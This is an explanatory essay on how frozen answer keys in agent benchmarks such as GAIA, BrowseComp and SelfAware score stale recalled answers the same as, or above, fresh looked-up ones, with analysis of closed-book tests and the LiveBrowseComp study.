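# Frozen answer keys in agent benchmarks and why they miss stale answers

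## What is a frozen gold answer, and how do agent benchmarks score with it?

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, open the resulting pages and write an answer from what it finds. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the more ambitious version, the deep research agent, as a system that takes a request in plain language and finds and uses internet content on its own to meet it. Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. The key's answer to a question is called the gold answer. In many of these benchmarks the gold answers are frozen, meaning that somebody wrote them while building the benchmark and nobody has revised them since.

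A recalled answer comes from the model's parameters or, in some agents, from stored results of earlier runs, with no new lookup. A fresh answer comes from a source the agent consulted during the test run. Either can be wrong, since an agent can open an inaccurate page, but many recalled answers, such as the year of a battle, are true and will stay true. Recalled answers cause problems when they are stale, meaning they were once true and are now false. For example, if a company has replaced its chief executive since the model was trained, the old name is a stale answer to the question of who runs the company.

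People give agents a search tool largely so that the agents will check. Whether a right answer on a benchmark is evidence that the agent checked depends on how the benchmark scores answers. The easiest way to see this is to follow one question from start to finish.

### A clinical trial with 90 participants

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) worked with paid annotators to write the 466 questions in *GAIA* (General AI Assistants), which test web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The questions have three levels of difficulty, with 146 at the easiest, 245 at the middle and 75 at the hardest. The team published the gold answers to 166 questions and withheld the other 300 answers for a public leaderboard.

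One of the easiest questions asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The question dates the trial to January–May 2018. The annotator who wrote it also recorded how they found the answer, 90. They searched Google for "nih", opened nih.gov, searched there for "h pylori acne", narrowed the results to clinical trials, opened the matching one, checked the dates, switched to the tabular view and scrolled down to the actual enrolment. These eight steps took eight minutes and required a web browser.

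Two more annotators then had to answer each question independently, and one recorded check of the trial question also gave 90. In total, the annotators tested 623 draft questions this way. About 68% were fine as written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time, including both checks and any repairs.

This procedure tests whether a question is clear. Three people who look up a fact at about the same time will agree on it even if it changes the following year. GAIA relies on its question writers to avoid answers that will go stale. It instructs them that the answer must not change with time, and it counts the possible deletion of the source as a change.

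The trial question follows that instruction well. *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, which appears to be a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a completed study with an actual enrolment of 90, so no more participants will be enrolled. The entry was last updated on 2 May 2018. Its study dates, March 2017 to March 2018, don't match the months in the question. The annotator may have taken those months from the entry's posting dates, but that is a guess.

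The question does less well on another instruction, that the answer should not exist on the internet in plain text, because the answer is in a labelled field of a public page. The GAIA paper has also included both the question and its answer since November 2023, so a model trained on that paper could answer 90 without consulting the registry.

### From "90" to a mark

GAIA's standard prompt tells the agent to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and to write numbers without commas or units. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, publishes the scoring function. It takes the agent's answer and the gold answer and returns true or false. How it compares them depends on the type of the gold answer. Since 90 is a number, the function strips any dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts the rest to a number and tests whether the two are equal. "90", "90.0" and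 "$90" all pass. "90 participants" fails because the function can't convert it to a number and substitutes infinity.

For text, the scorer ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization. For lists, it splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, requires the same number of items, and compares the items in order. Mialon and colleagues call the whole procedure "quasi exact match".

The scoring function can mark a correct answer wrong. One of the hardest sample questions asks for an astronaut's surname and his minutes in space, with commas as thousands separators, and the gold answer in the paper is "White; 5876". If an agent follows the instructions and writes "White; 5,876", the published code splits the answer into three items and marks it wrong because the gold answer has only two.

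For stale answers, it matters that the scoring function never receives the date of the test, the agent's searches or the pages it opened. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* requires only a question identifier and an answer for each question. The reasoning trace, the agent's record of its steps, is optional, and the score is the percentage of right answers. An agent that submits "90" gets the point whether it opened the registry, recalled the registry from training, or recalled the GAIA paper.

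### What the GAIA team conceded

Mialon and colleagues anticipated most of this. They write that a model may have memorised a piece of evidence or may find it by web search, and that most questions can be solved equally well with different combinations of abilities. They therefore don't claim to measure tool use in detail. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which the annotators had used a browser, which Mialon and colleagues attribute mostly to memory. In their limitations section, they add that GAIA does not evaluate the trace, because several routes can lead to the right answer, they saw no simple way to grade a route, and they preferred a benchmark that is easy to use. At the time, OpenAI's interface also did not return a detailed log of tool calls.

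Yet the same paper argues that memorisation is a small risk because anyone could inspect the steps in the trace. This is a weak safeguard, since scoring doesn't include that check. The better defence is that most questions require the agent to combine several facts, so a single memorised string won't be enough. That seems reasonable for the two harder levels, but it offers little protection for a question whose answer is one field on one page.

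GAIA also takes into account that web evidence can change. Somebody may edit a Wikipedia article between the day an annotator writes a question and the day an agent attempts it. Some questions therefore name a version or a date. A sample question about ice cream asks for the US butterfat standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, and the astronaut question counts time in space as of August 2023. GAIA also favors sources that will probably last, such as Wikipedia or arXiv, a repository of research papers. Dating a question protects the key, because what a page reported in 2020 will not change, but it also means that an agent needs no knowledge of the present to answer.

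Even so, Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay, because its answers may leak into training data on a large scale and information that the questions depend on may vanish from the web. They don't list the case where a page stays up but the figure on it changes, presumably because the instruction to annotators was meant to rule it out. They write that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making" and suggest removing broken questions and adding new ones each year.

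By 2026, Hugging Face had closed the benchmark's leaderboard for questions with public answers, calling it no longer informative. It listed a score of 93.36% on the hidden questions, dated 3 June 2026. Human annotators scored 92% in 2023.

### Why freeze the answers at all?

There is a good case for freezing the answers, in large part because it saves annotator time. GAIA took two hours of annotation per question, more than 900 hours in total, and later runs of the benchmark need none. Mialon and colleagues think this one-time effort is small compared with the potential harm of many untrustworthy evaluations. Checking an existing key also takes a lot of time. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the evidence behind another benchmark's answers to 1,005 questions.

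A frozen key with a simple matching rule also keeps judgement out of the scoring, so the same answer gets the same score no matter who runs the comparison. The obvious alternative in 2023 was to have a stronger language model assess each answer. Mialon and colleagues distrusted this approach because there is no stronger model to judge the strongest one, and because a judge's errors can be subtle.

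A frozen key also lets researchers compare agents over time. An agent from 2024 and an agent from 2026 are scored against the same answers, so a difference in their scores may reflect a difference between the agents. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA, which ranks agents by reliability as well as accuracy, answers that are unique and verifiable also let researchers measure whether an agent is consistent across repeated runs and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

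Critics of search benchmarks, if anything, want more freezing. Chen and colleagues object that agents usually search the live web through commercial services whose workings outsiders can't inspect and whose results keep changing, so two laboratories can't run the same experiment. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, raises the same objection. The objection is fair, but a repeatable score only guarantees that the same answer gets the same mark on any date, even if that answer has since become false.

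### Three more answer keys

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which predates today's search agents, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote using a saved copy of English Wikipedia. Most of the questions require facts from two articles. For example, one asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" was due out, and the gold answer is Malfunkshun.

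BrowseComp, which Wei and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to verify. According to Allabadi and colleagues, each question writer started with a person, place or thing, picked a set of properties that together fit nothing else, and asked what has them all. Another person had to fail to find the answer within ten minutes, and the models available at the time had to fail too. Agents search the live web for the answer.

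Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working websites for *WebArena* (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a store's content manager) and filled them with data from real sites. The benchmark's 812 tasks include requests for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, and requests for action, such as posting a question on the forum. A program checks the actions by inspecting the site afterwards.

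WebArena compares answers to its information tasks with the key in three ways. Some answers must match the key exactly. Others need only contain the required words, such as a customer's name and email address. Where the wording can vary more, GPT-4 decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, so "2 hour 58 minutes" can match "2h58min". BrowseComp also uses a language model as judge. Chen and colleagues follow its procedure and have GPT-4.1 compare each final answer with the gold answer. GAIA has its own scoring function, but *BrowseMaster* (2025), a paper about a web-browsing agent, uses GPT-4o to grade GAIA answers instead.

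A judge of this kind is less strict about wording than exact match, and would presumably accept "90 participants". It should still reject "91", even if the registry showed 91 on the day of the test, because it is meant to compare the answer with a key of 90.

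## When does a stale answer score as well as a fresh one?

When an agent answers a question on the live web, three dates determine whether a stale answer can earn the point. The gold answer is true as of the answer date, the agent's recalled answer is true as of the memory date, and the agent answers the question on the test date. Some earlier research on outdated answers needed only two dates. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), for example, compares answers that were true in 2018 with answers that were true in 2021, and predicts how long a fact is likely to last. A benchmark adds the answer date because the scorer compares the agent's answer with a key that may itself be out of date.

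Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat a fact as a function of time. "Who coaches this team?" has one answer for as long as a coach holds the job, and a different answer from the day the next coach starts. Write v(t) for the true answer on date t, and A, M and T for the answer, memory and test dates. The gold answer is then v(A), the recalled answer is v(M) and the fresh answer is v(T), which gives three rules:

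- The recalled answer scores if v(M) = v(A).
- The fresh answer scores if v(T) = v(A).
- The recalled answer is stale if v(M) ≠ v(T).

The scoring function makes one of the first two comparisons, depending on which answer the agent submits. It can't make the last one, because it receives v(T) only if the agent submits it, and even then it can't identify it as v(T).

Three values can agree or differ in exactly five ways, so five cases cover every possible history.

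| Case | When the fact changed | Recalled answer | Fresh answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | True, scores | True, scores | Enrolment in a completed trial |
| 2 | After the memory date, before the answer date | Stale, fails | True, scores | A footballer's new club, with a key written after his move |
| 3 | After both the memory date and the answer date | Stale, scores | True, fails | The most populous country, for a model trained before 2023 |
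| 4 | After the answer date, before the memory date | True, fails | True, fails | The same question, for a model that has learned of the change |
| 5 | Before the answer date and again after it, with the memory older than both changes | Stale, fails | True, fails | A company that has replaced its chief executive twice |

The second column gives the simplest history for each case, but others are possible. For example, all three values also differ if the key is older than the model's memory and the fact changed once between the two and again afterwards.

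Every case occurs in real data. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote financial questions whose gold answers a program recomputes every day, and tracked the answers to 109 of them from 14 to 16 September 2026. If a model had memorised the answers of 14 September and were tested on the 16th against a key frozen on the 15th, the paper's totals would put 33 questions in case 1, seven in case 2, nine in case 3, four in case 4 and 56 in case 5. Case 5 is far more common here than it would be for heads of government or populations, because most of the questions concern market data such as prices and trading volumes.

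The four questions under case 4 had answers that changed on the 15th and changed back on the 16th. For one Hong Kong stock, the rounded daily price change went from −0.01 to 0.01 and back to −0.01 Hong Kong dollars. A model that repeated the correct answer from the 14th would therefore be wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th, even with no new information.

### The most populous country

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, released SelfAware, a question set for testing whether language models recognise unanswerable questions. It includes 2,337 answerable questions for contrast. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Benchmarks Age* that one question in the set asks for the most populated country in the world and has China as its gold answer. A United Nations press release dated 24 April 2023, *India to overtake China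 as world's most populous country in April 2023*, projected that India would pass China by the end of that month.

In case 3, a model whose memory predates the change gets the point if it answers "China" from memory, but loses it if it searches the web and answers "India". A newer model may recall "India" without searching and also lose the point, which is case 4. The case therefore depends on the model as well as the question, so one question can move between cases even if the benchmark stays the same.

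A benchmark's release date shows only how recent its gold answers could be. Yin and colleagues released SelfAware in May 2023, after the projected crossing, so the release date alone would suggest India as the gold answer. But they took the answerable questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which came out between 2016 and 2018. The gold answer therefore presumably dates from 2018 or earlier, at least five years before SelfAware's release.

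The date of the change is also uncertain. The United Nations called its date approximate and subject to revision, and India had postponed its 2021 census. UN DESA's *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, a policy brief from the UN's economic and social affairs department, put India's 2023 population at 1,429 million and China's at 1,426 million, a difference of about 0.2%. For some months around the change, nobody could have said with much confidence which answer was stale, but that doubt no longer mattered by 2025, when Jiang and colleagues checked.

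Other questions are mismarked in the same way. Jiang and colleagues selected the SelfAware questions whose answers can change, about 276 of them, and compared each model's response with the gold answer and with an answer from the web in July 2025. Judging by their percentages, Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave an outdated answer that matched the key on about 28 questions and a current answer that didn't match it on about 42. For GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the counts were about 20 and 61, respectively.

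These counts are rough. GPT-4o-mini's two figures add up to 81, but the same comparison found only 78 questions with outdated gold answers, so the language model that judged the matches must have judged a few inconsistently. Human checkers accepted about 90% of a sample of the web answers, so some of those are wrong too. SelfAware also isn't a test of search agents, and its questions are much easier than those in GAIA or BrowseComp. The results still show that a frozen key can mark a model right for an outdated answer and wrong for a current one.

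### Indifferent and reversed scores

The scoring has two separate faults. On the clinical trial question from GAIA, an agent gets the same score whether it recalled 90 or looked it up, though neither mark is wrong. On the population question, a model that answers from an old memory gets the point for a false answer, while a true answer gets none.

The difference matters when someone ranks agents. Suppose two agents use the same model, but one always searches and the other never does. They tie on a hundred questions like the trial question. On a hundred questions like the population question, the agent that never searches wins 100 to 0 if the model's memory is old enough, which misleads the reader in a way the tie does not.

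The two faults also need different fixes. Changing the key from "China" to "India" removes the reversal, because "India" is then marked correct and "China" is marked wrong. Updating the key for the trial question changes nothing, because 90 is already the right answer.

When the fresh and recalled answers both fail, as in cases 4 and 5, the score is again the same whether or not the agent searched, but now a true answer is marked wrong. In case 4 the score is too low for both agents. In case 5 it is too low only for the agent that searched, because the recalled answer is stale and should fail. A key that no agent matches may be easier to notice than a reversed score, because somebody will probably check the key if every good agent gives the same "wrong" answer. If some agents are marked right, the question looks like one that separates strong agents from weak ones.

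All of this assumes that a lookup returns the current value, which it often does, but an agent can also open an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collects 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that have since reversed, and shows that one outdated document can override an answer the model gets right on its own. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect with BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions with supporting passages. When GPT-4o-mini answered without the passages, it agreed with current facts more often than with the gold answers, by 4.4 percentage points. Adding the passages reversed this, and it agreed with the gold answers more often by 14.9 points.

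An agent therefore gets the point on the population question if it finds an old page saying "China", but not if it finds an accurate one. In a snapshot environment, where every page stays as it was when saved, even a careful lookup returns the old value.

### Newer models leave fewer stale answers to detect

Case 2 is the only one in which a stale answer loses a point that a fresh answer would have earned. For example, *AntiLeakBench* (2024) asks which team Lionel Messi belongs to, and it stores both the current answer, Inter Miami, and the former one, Paris Saint-Germain. A model trained before his move answers Paris Saint-Germain from memory. A key written after the move lists Inter Miami, and a web search returns the same answer for as long as he plays there, so the agent has to search to get the point.

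Case 2 requires the fact to change after the memory date and before the answer date, so the model's memory must be older than the key. Freezing the key fixes the answer date, but developers train each new generation of models on later data. Once the memory date has passed the answer date, a fact that changes only once can't fall into case 2. If it changed before the answer date, the model has learned the new value, and if it changed later, the key is wrong.

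A frozen benchmark should therefore get worse at detecting stale answers as the models it tests get newer, even if every gold answer stays true. It should work best in its first months, against models trained before anyone wrote the key. Both claims are inferences from the three dates, not measured results.

In the September answers from LiveSearch, seven questions fall under case 2 when the memory is from the 14th and the key is from the 15th. When the dates are swapped, only the four questions whose values changed and then returned do. A rounded price change is probably much more likely to return to an earlier value than the name of a chief executive is.

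A model's memory date is often earlier than its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the inference needs a qualification. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. The model still contained some of the newer knowledge. Further training on a sample of questions with 2022 answers improved its score on other questions for that year by up to 62%, even though the prompts didn't mention a year.

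*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the reason to the training data. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they predicted versions from 2019 best. Recent crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. But models trained on the Pile, an older dataset, fitted its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia well.

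Repetition in training data may also matter. According to *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), earlier medical reviews appear more often than later ones in the OLMo models' training data, which may be why outdated medical conclusions persist. The same would apply to the population question, since for decades almost every text on the subject named China.

A model also has no single memory date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly one for each stage of training. Elbadry and colleagues report two answers from the same version of Llama 2 that show how far apart the dates can be. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was still governor at the model's cutoff in September 2022. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club in December 2020. The memory date in the five cases is therefore the date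 of the particular fact the model recalls.

This lag makes case 2 last longer than the training cutoffs suggest. If a model still names Messi's old club, the key, which is current, correctly marks the answer wrong. The lag also prolongs the reversal, where the key is out of date. A model trained on data from 2024 that still answers "China" gets a point it would have lost by learning the new fact.

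The lag in current models is hard to estimate because the clearest results come from Llama 2 and RedPajama, which are years old. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked for facts on which four small open models preferred the older answer but could produce the newer one if the prompt contained a time cue. After filtering for whether the model could recover the newer fact, it found such conflicts at rates of 4% to 10%. The problem persists in these models but affects a minority of facts, so it would be a mistake to assume that every model is three years behind its cutoff.

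### Isn't a correct answer correct, however the agent reached it?

A developer might make the strong objection that none of this matters, because users want correct answers and don't care where they come from. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade how an agent reaches its answer, partly because several routes can be good. Looking up a fact that will never change, such as the enrolment of a completed trial, takes time and money, and the BoolQ passages show that reading a document can make an answer worse. An agent that recalls such a fact correctly has served its user well.

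The reply works if the score only certifies the answers on the test. The claim "This agent gave true answers to these hundred questions" holds even if the agent recalled all of them. But the reply only justifies giving recalled and looked-up answers the same score, not scoring a stale answer above a fresh one, because "China" is no longer correct however the agent arrived at it.

People also use benchmark scores to predict how an agent will do on questions outside the test, and for this it matters whether the agent searched or recalled. Suppose two agents get full marks on a benchmark of settled facts, one by searching and the other by recall. A user then asks each for the chief executives of 100 companies, 20 of which have replaced theirs since the model's memory date. The agent that searches can get all 100 right, while the agent that recalls can get at most 80. The user could not have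 predicted this difference from the benchmark scores, which were identical.

Wang and colleagues make the related complaint that frozen answers in financial benchmarks reward memorisation once they have leaked into training data. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on newly published text and on predicting events, and found that performance declined over time. That supports the worry only indirectly, since predicting an event is a different task from looking one up.

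An agent that recalled what it knew and searched only when unsure could do well on both settled and changing facts if it were unsure about the facts that had changed, but models don't seem to be. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether various signals could separate facts that had changed since a model's training from facts that hadn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six open models, existing methods based on uncertainty or on signs of correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.57. A simple classifier that they trained on the models' internal activations scored between 0.83 and 0.95. So these models carry some information about which of their facts are out of date, but their confidence barely reflects it. An agent that searched only when its confidence was low would skip many of the lookups it needed.

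The experiment covered four kinds of fact (heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners) and used models with no search tool and cutoffs no later than June 2024. A developer can also tell an agent to search even when it is confident of the answer. Wang and colleagues did this in LiveSearch, where the agent's instructions give the date and direct it to rely on its tools' results instead of its memory. Such an instruction may well work, but on questions whose answers never change, an agent that ignores it scores the same as one that follows it.

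## How much can agents answer without looking anything up?

An agent that ignores an instruction to search loses no points on a question it can answer from memory. How much this matters depends on how many such questions a benchmark contains. Researchers can measure this by removing all search and browsing tools, asking the same questions and scoring the answers against the same key. The share that the model gets right is its closed-book score.

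The closed-book test takes little work because the answer key already exists, but its results are easy to overinterpret. A correct answer shows that the model could produce the gold answer without a lookup. The model may have learned the fact, worked it out from clues in the question, or seen the question and its answer together in training data. The score doesn't show which of these happened, or what the same model does once it has a search tool.

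### GPT-4 on GAIA in 2023

Mialon and colleagues ran an early version of the test. Without tools, GPT-4 answered 9.1% of GAIA's easiest questions, 2.6% of the middle level and none of the hardest. The newer GPT-4 Turbo answered 13.0%, 5.5% and none, which is about 7% of the whole benchmark. With plugins the team picked by hand for each question, GPT-4 reached 30.3% and 9.7% on the first two levels.

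The team attributes GPT-4's success on browsing questions mostly to memory. But some GAIA questions, such as one about a dismantled Rubik's cube, are self-contained puzzles that a model could in principle solve by reasoning alone.

A closed-book score also depends on how readily the model guesses, not just on what it can recall, because the scorer treats a refusal like a wrong guess. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to name the city where some Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. Without a browser, it replied that it couldn't access the internet and gave no answer. With a browser, it correctly answered Saint Petersburg.

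### Six models and four benchmarks in 2026

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a much larger test, published in May 2026 by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They gave six models the questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a collection of hard academic questions from experts. Closed-book scores averaged 38.9% over the 24 pairs of model and benchmark. They ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp correctly.

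Since that range includes GAIA, even the weakest of the six models answered at least a fifth of GAIA's questions with no tools. That is nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's 7%, but the difference in scoring favors the newer models. Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs, while the 2026 figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions right at least once in four attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt would be between about 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once, and 44.5%, if it got them right every time. The same reasoning puts the mean for a single attempt between about 10% and 39%.

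The prompt also raises the scores by instructing the model to commit to its best answer and to make an educated guess when uncertain. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could produce from memory, but the score then includes answers the model would have hedged or withheld in normal use.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because the researchers had to fit the test to each developer's interface. They switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek V4, left it uncontrolled for MiniMax M2.5 and set it to high for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. BrowseComp questions require combining several clues, so a model that can't reason at length is probably at a disadvantage. The low end of the range is also uncertain. According to The Decoder, a second chart, covering nine models, shows BrowseComp scores from 11% to 44.5%, while the study's text gives 20% to 44%.

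HLE should be treated separately from the other three. Many of its questions test reasoning and specialist knowledge, so answering them without a search doesn't indicate a problem. The BrowseComp and GAIA scores matter more here because people use those benchmarks to judge how well an agent finds information.

### Does an agent that could answer from memory do so?

A model that can answer a question without tools may still look the answer up when it has them, so comparing its scores with and without search only partly shows how much it relies on memory. Kimi K2.6 averages 62.4% on BrowseComp with search. Without search, it solves 25.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. At least 37 of the 62 points must therefore come from questions it never solved from memory. For MiniMax M2.5, the minimum is 16 of 60 points.

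These floors are approximate. The study reports what appear to be the same closed-book scores under the name BrowseComp in one place and BrowseComp-Plus in another, but BrowseComp-Plus is a subset of BrowseComp with its own fixed collection of documents. The floors also leave a large remainder (44 points for MiniMax M2.5) that could have come from either memory or search.

To understand that remainder, the researchers examined the agents' searches. More than half of the queries came from the model's own hypothesis rather than a lead in earlier results. That share rises to between 70% and 80% as a search goes on, according to The Decoder, and when supporting evidence turned up, the four models examined used it only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer and use the web to confirm it, a habit they call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

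That is a real problem if the aim is to measure discovery, because an agent that can only confirm its own guesses will do badly on a question where it has no guess. It is much less of a problem for stale answers. Suppose an agent guesses "China" on the population question, searches to confirm this and reads that India has passed it. If it then answers "India", its answer is up to date, even though its query came from an outdated guess. A competent human would also approach many BrowseComp questions by forming a hypothesis and checking it. To avoid stale answers, the agent has to change its answer when a page contradicts its guess, and knowing where the query came from isn't enough to tell whether it will.

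#### Searching with the evidence removed

The study's second experiment comes closer. The researchers gave the agents a search tool that covered only the BrowseComp-Plus collection, where every document is labeled by whether it helps to answer a given question. They then removed all the documents that supported the right answers. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only superficially relevant, so agents could search as often as they liked but could never confirm a right answer.

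The models scored far lower with a useless search tool than with no tool at all. The mean score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with the useless tool. Kimi K2.6 got only 2.3% right, compared with 25.5% when it had no tools, and MiniMax M2.5 got 8.0%, compared with 44.5%. If the agents had been answering from memory regardless of what their searches returned, the useless tool should have made little difference.

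The agents abandoned or never reached correct answers to these questions, even though the same models could answer them unaided. So the agents can't simply have been recalling answers and ignoring the web. The result fits an explanation in which an agent recalls an answer but keeps it only if a document supports it.

Some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may, however, come from the change of instructions. The closed-book prompt instructs the model to guess, while the study's default prompt for search agents instructs them to cross-check credible and diverse sources and to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows the second prompt and finds no support should be reluctant to name an answer. Agents that run out of steps are asked for a final answer, but only one based on the information they have gathered. Repeating the closed-book test with the cautious prompt would show how much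 of the fall comes from the instructions. The misleading documents left in the collection may also account for some of it, by steering agents towards a wrong candidate.

Other researchers have seen agents drop correct answers in this way. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a search returned nothing and the model replaced a correct remembered answer with "insufficient information". In other cases it describes, the search returned a wrong identifier although the model remembered the right one.

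#### Agents that keep their answer anyway

Agents can also answer correctly when the documents they retrieve are wrong. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that writes a new document for each query, to control whether the agent sees true, false or irrelevant material. When every document contained serious factual errors, GPT-5-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and all twelve systems tested got at least 10% right. The true answers can hardly have come from the documents. In a small check, human annotators rated supposedly false documents as accurate in only one of 31 judgements.

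The difference in questions is probably the main reason agents keep their recalled answers here but drop them in the blocked-evidence test. HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, which a model may have seen many times, while a recalled answer to a BrowseComp question is often a candidate that fits most of the clues. The false documents may also have been easy to dismiss. Rousseau and colleagues didn't make them agree with one another, and their annotators found some of the errors easy to spot with prior knowledge of the topic.

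For stale answers, trusting memory over documents is the more worrying behaviour. In this experiment the documents are wrong and the model's memory is right, so an agent that trusts its memory answers correctly. Once a fact has changed, accurate documents contradict the memory, and the same behaviour produces a stale answer. Both answers match the key if it is old enough, so the agent gets the point each time. Neither experiment covers this situation, because both use questions whose gold answers the researchers treat as true throughout. An agent that resists obvious falsehoods may not also resist accurate corrections.

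Developers sometimes report that their own agents rely on memory. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, gives results on 101 open-ended research tasks, which graders marked against expert-written criteria. It attributes the agent's lower score partly to its tendency to rely on internal knowledge instead of searching extensively. This is more direct evidence than a closed-book score, because the agent could search but didn't do so enough. However, the tasks called for long reports, and an agent may well behave differently when it has to find one short answer.

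### A benchmark of questions from the last 90 days

In response to its findings, the 2026 study introduced LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that resemble BrowseComp's but depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the set was built. The questions started from news stories and from databases of films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The set excludes prominent events, which a model could guess or might already have seen.

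For example, one annotator started from the database entry for an eight-minute film released in the UK on 2 March 2026. The question never names it. It describes two production companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero, and a single artist who both directs and performs. The agent has to work out the film's title, *Where do I go from Here?*

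Three people checked the evidence for each question, and three people tried to solve it by web search within 30 minutes. If they succeeded, the team dropped the question as too easy. Three people also looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, since a question that older pages can answer doesn't test recent knowledge. A fourth person reviewed each set of checks. The team also ran four models eight times on each question to look for alternative answers, and people inspected every candidate.

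Without tools, every model scored below 2%, or at most six of the 335 questions. The design therefore achieves its first aim of leaving the model nothing useful to recall. With tools, the eleven models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
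| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts. The study's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, which holds for nine of the eleven models. The average drop is still large, at about 29 points, and the largest is 35.8. The two exceptions are DeepSeek V4 Pro, which falls by 23.1 points, and DeepSeek v3.2, which falls by only 13.8. The smaller drop for DeepSeek v3.2 matters for the rankings.

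#### Is memory the reason for the drop?

The researchers' best evidence is a comparison with people. They recruited annotators who hadn't written any of the questions and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. These annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The researchers argue that if the new questions are no harder for people, the models do worse on them because they can't rely on memory.

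This is a good control, and few benchmarks have one. But it assumes that questions equally hard for people are also equally hard for agents, apart from what the agents remember. A person can use any search engine and can open sites that block automated visitors. The agents all used one commercial search service, and the new questions are about deliberately obscure subjects, which may have few pages about them. According to the study, a different search index could change the results.

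If memory inflates BrowseComp scores, models that recall more should fall further when memory no longer helps. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp closed-book and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%, yet their scores dropped by almost the same amount, 32.4 and 30.7 points. Two models are too few to refute the memory explanation, especially as a closed-book score misses partial knowledge that can guide a search without being enough to answer the question. Still, the closed-book score doesn't seem to measure, even roughly, how much memory contributes to a model's score with tools.

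#### Do the rankings change?

The study also claims that BrowseComp rankings don't reliably predict performance when models can't rely on memory. Its evidence is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with BrowseComp is 0.87 for BrowseComp-ZH and 0.74 for LiveBrowseComp (the scores in the table above give 0.77 for the latter).

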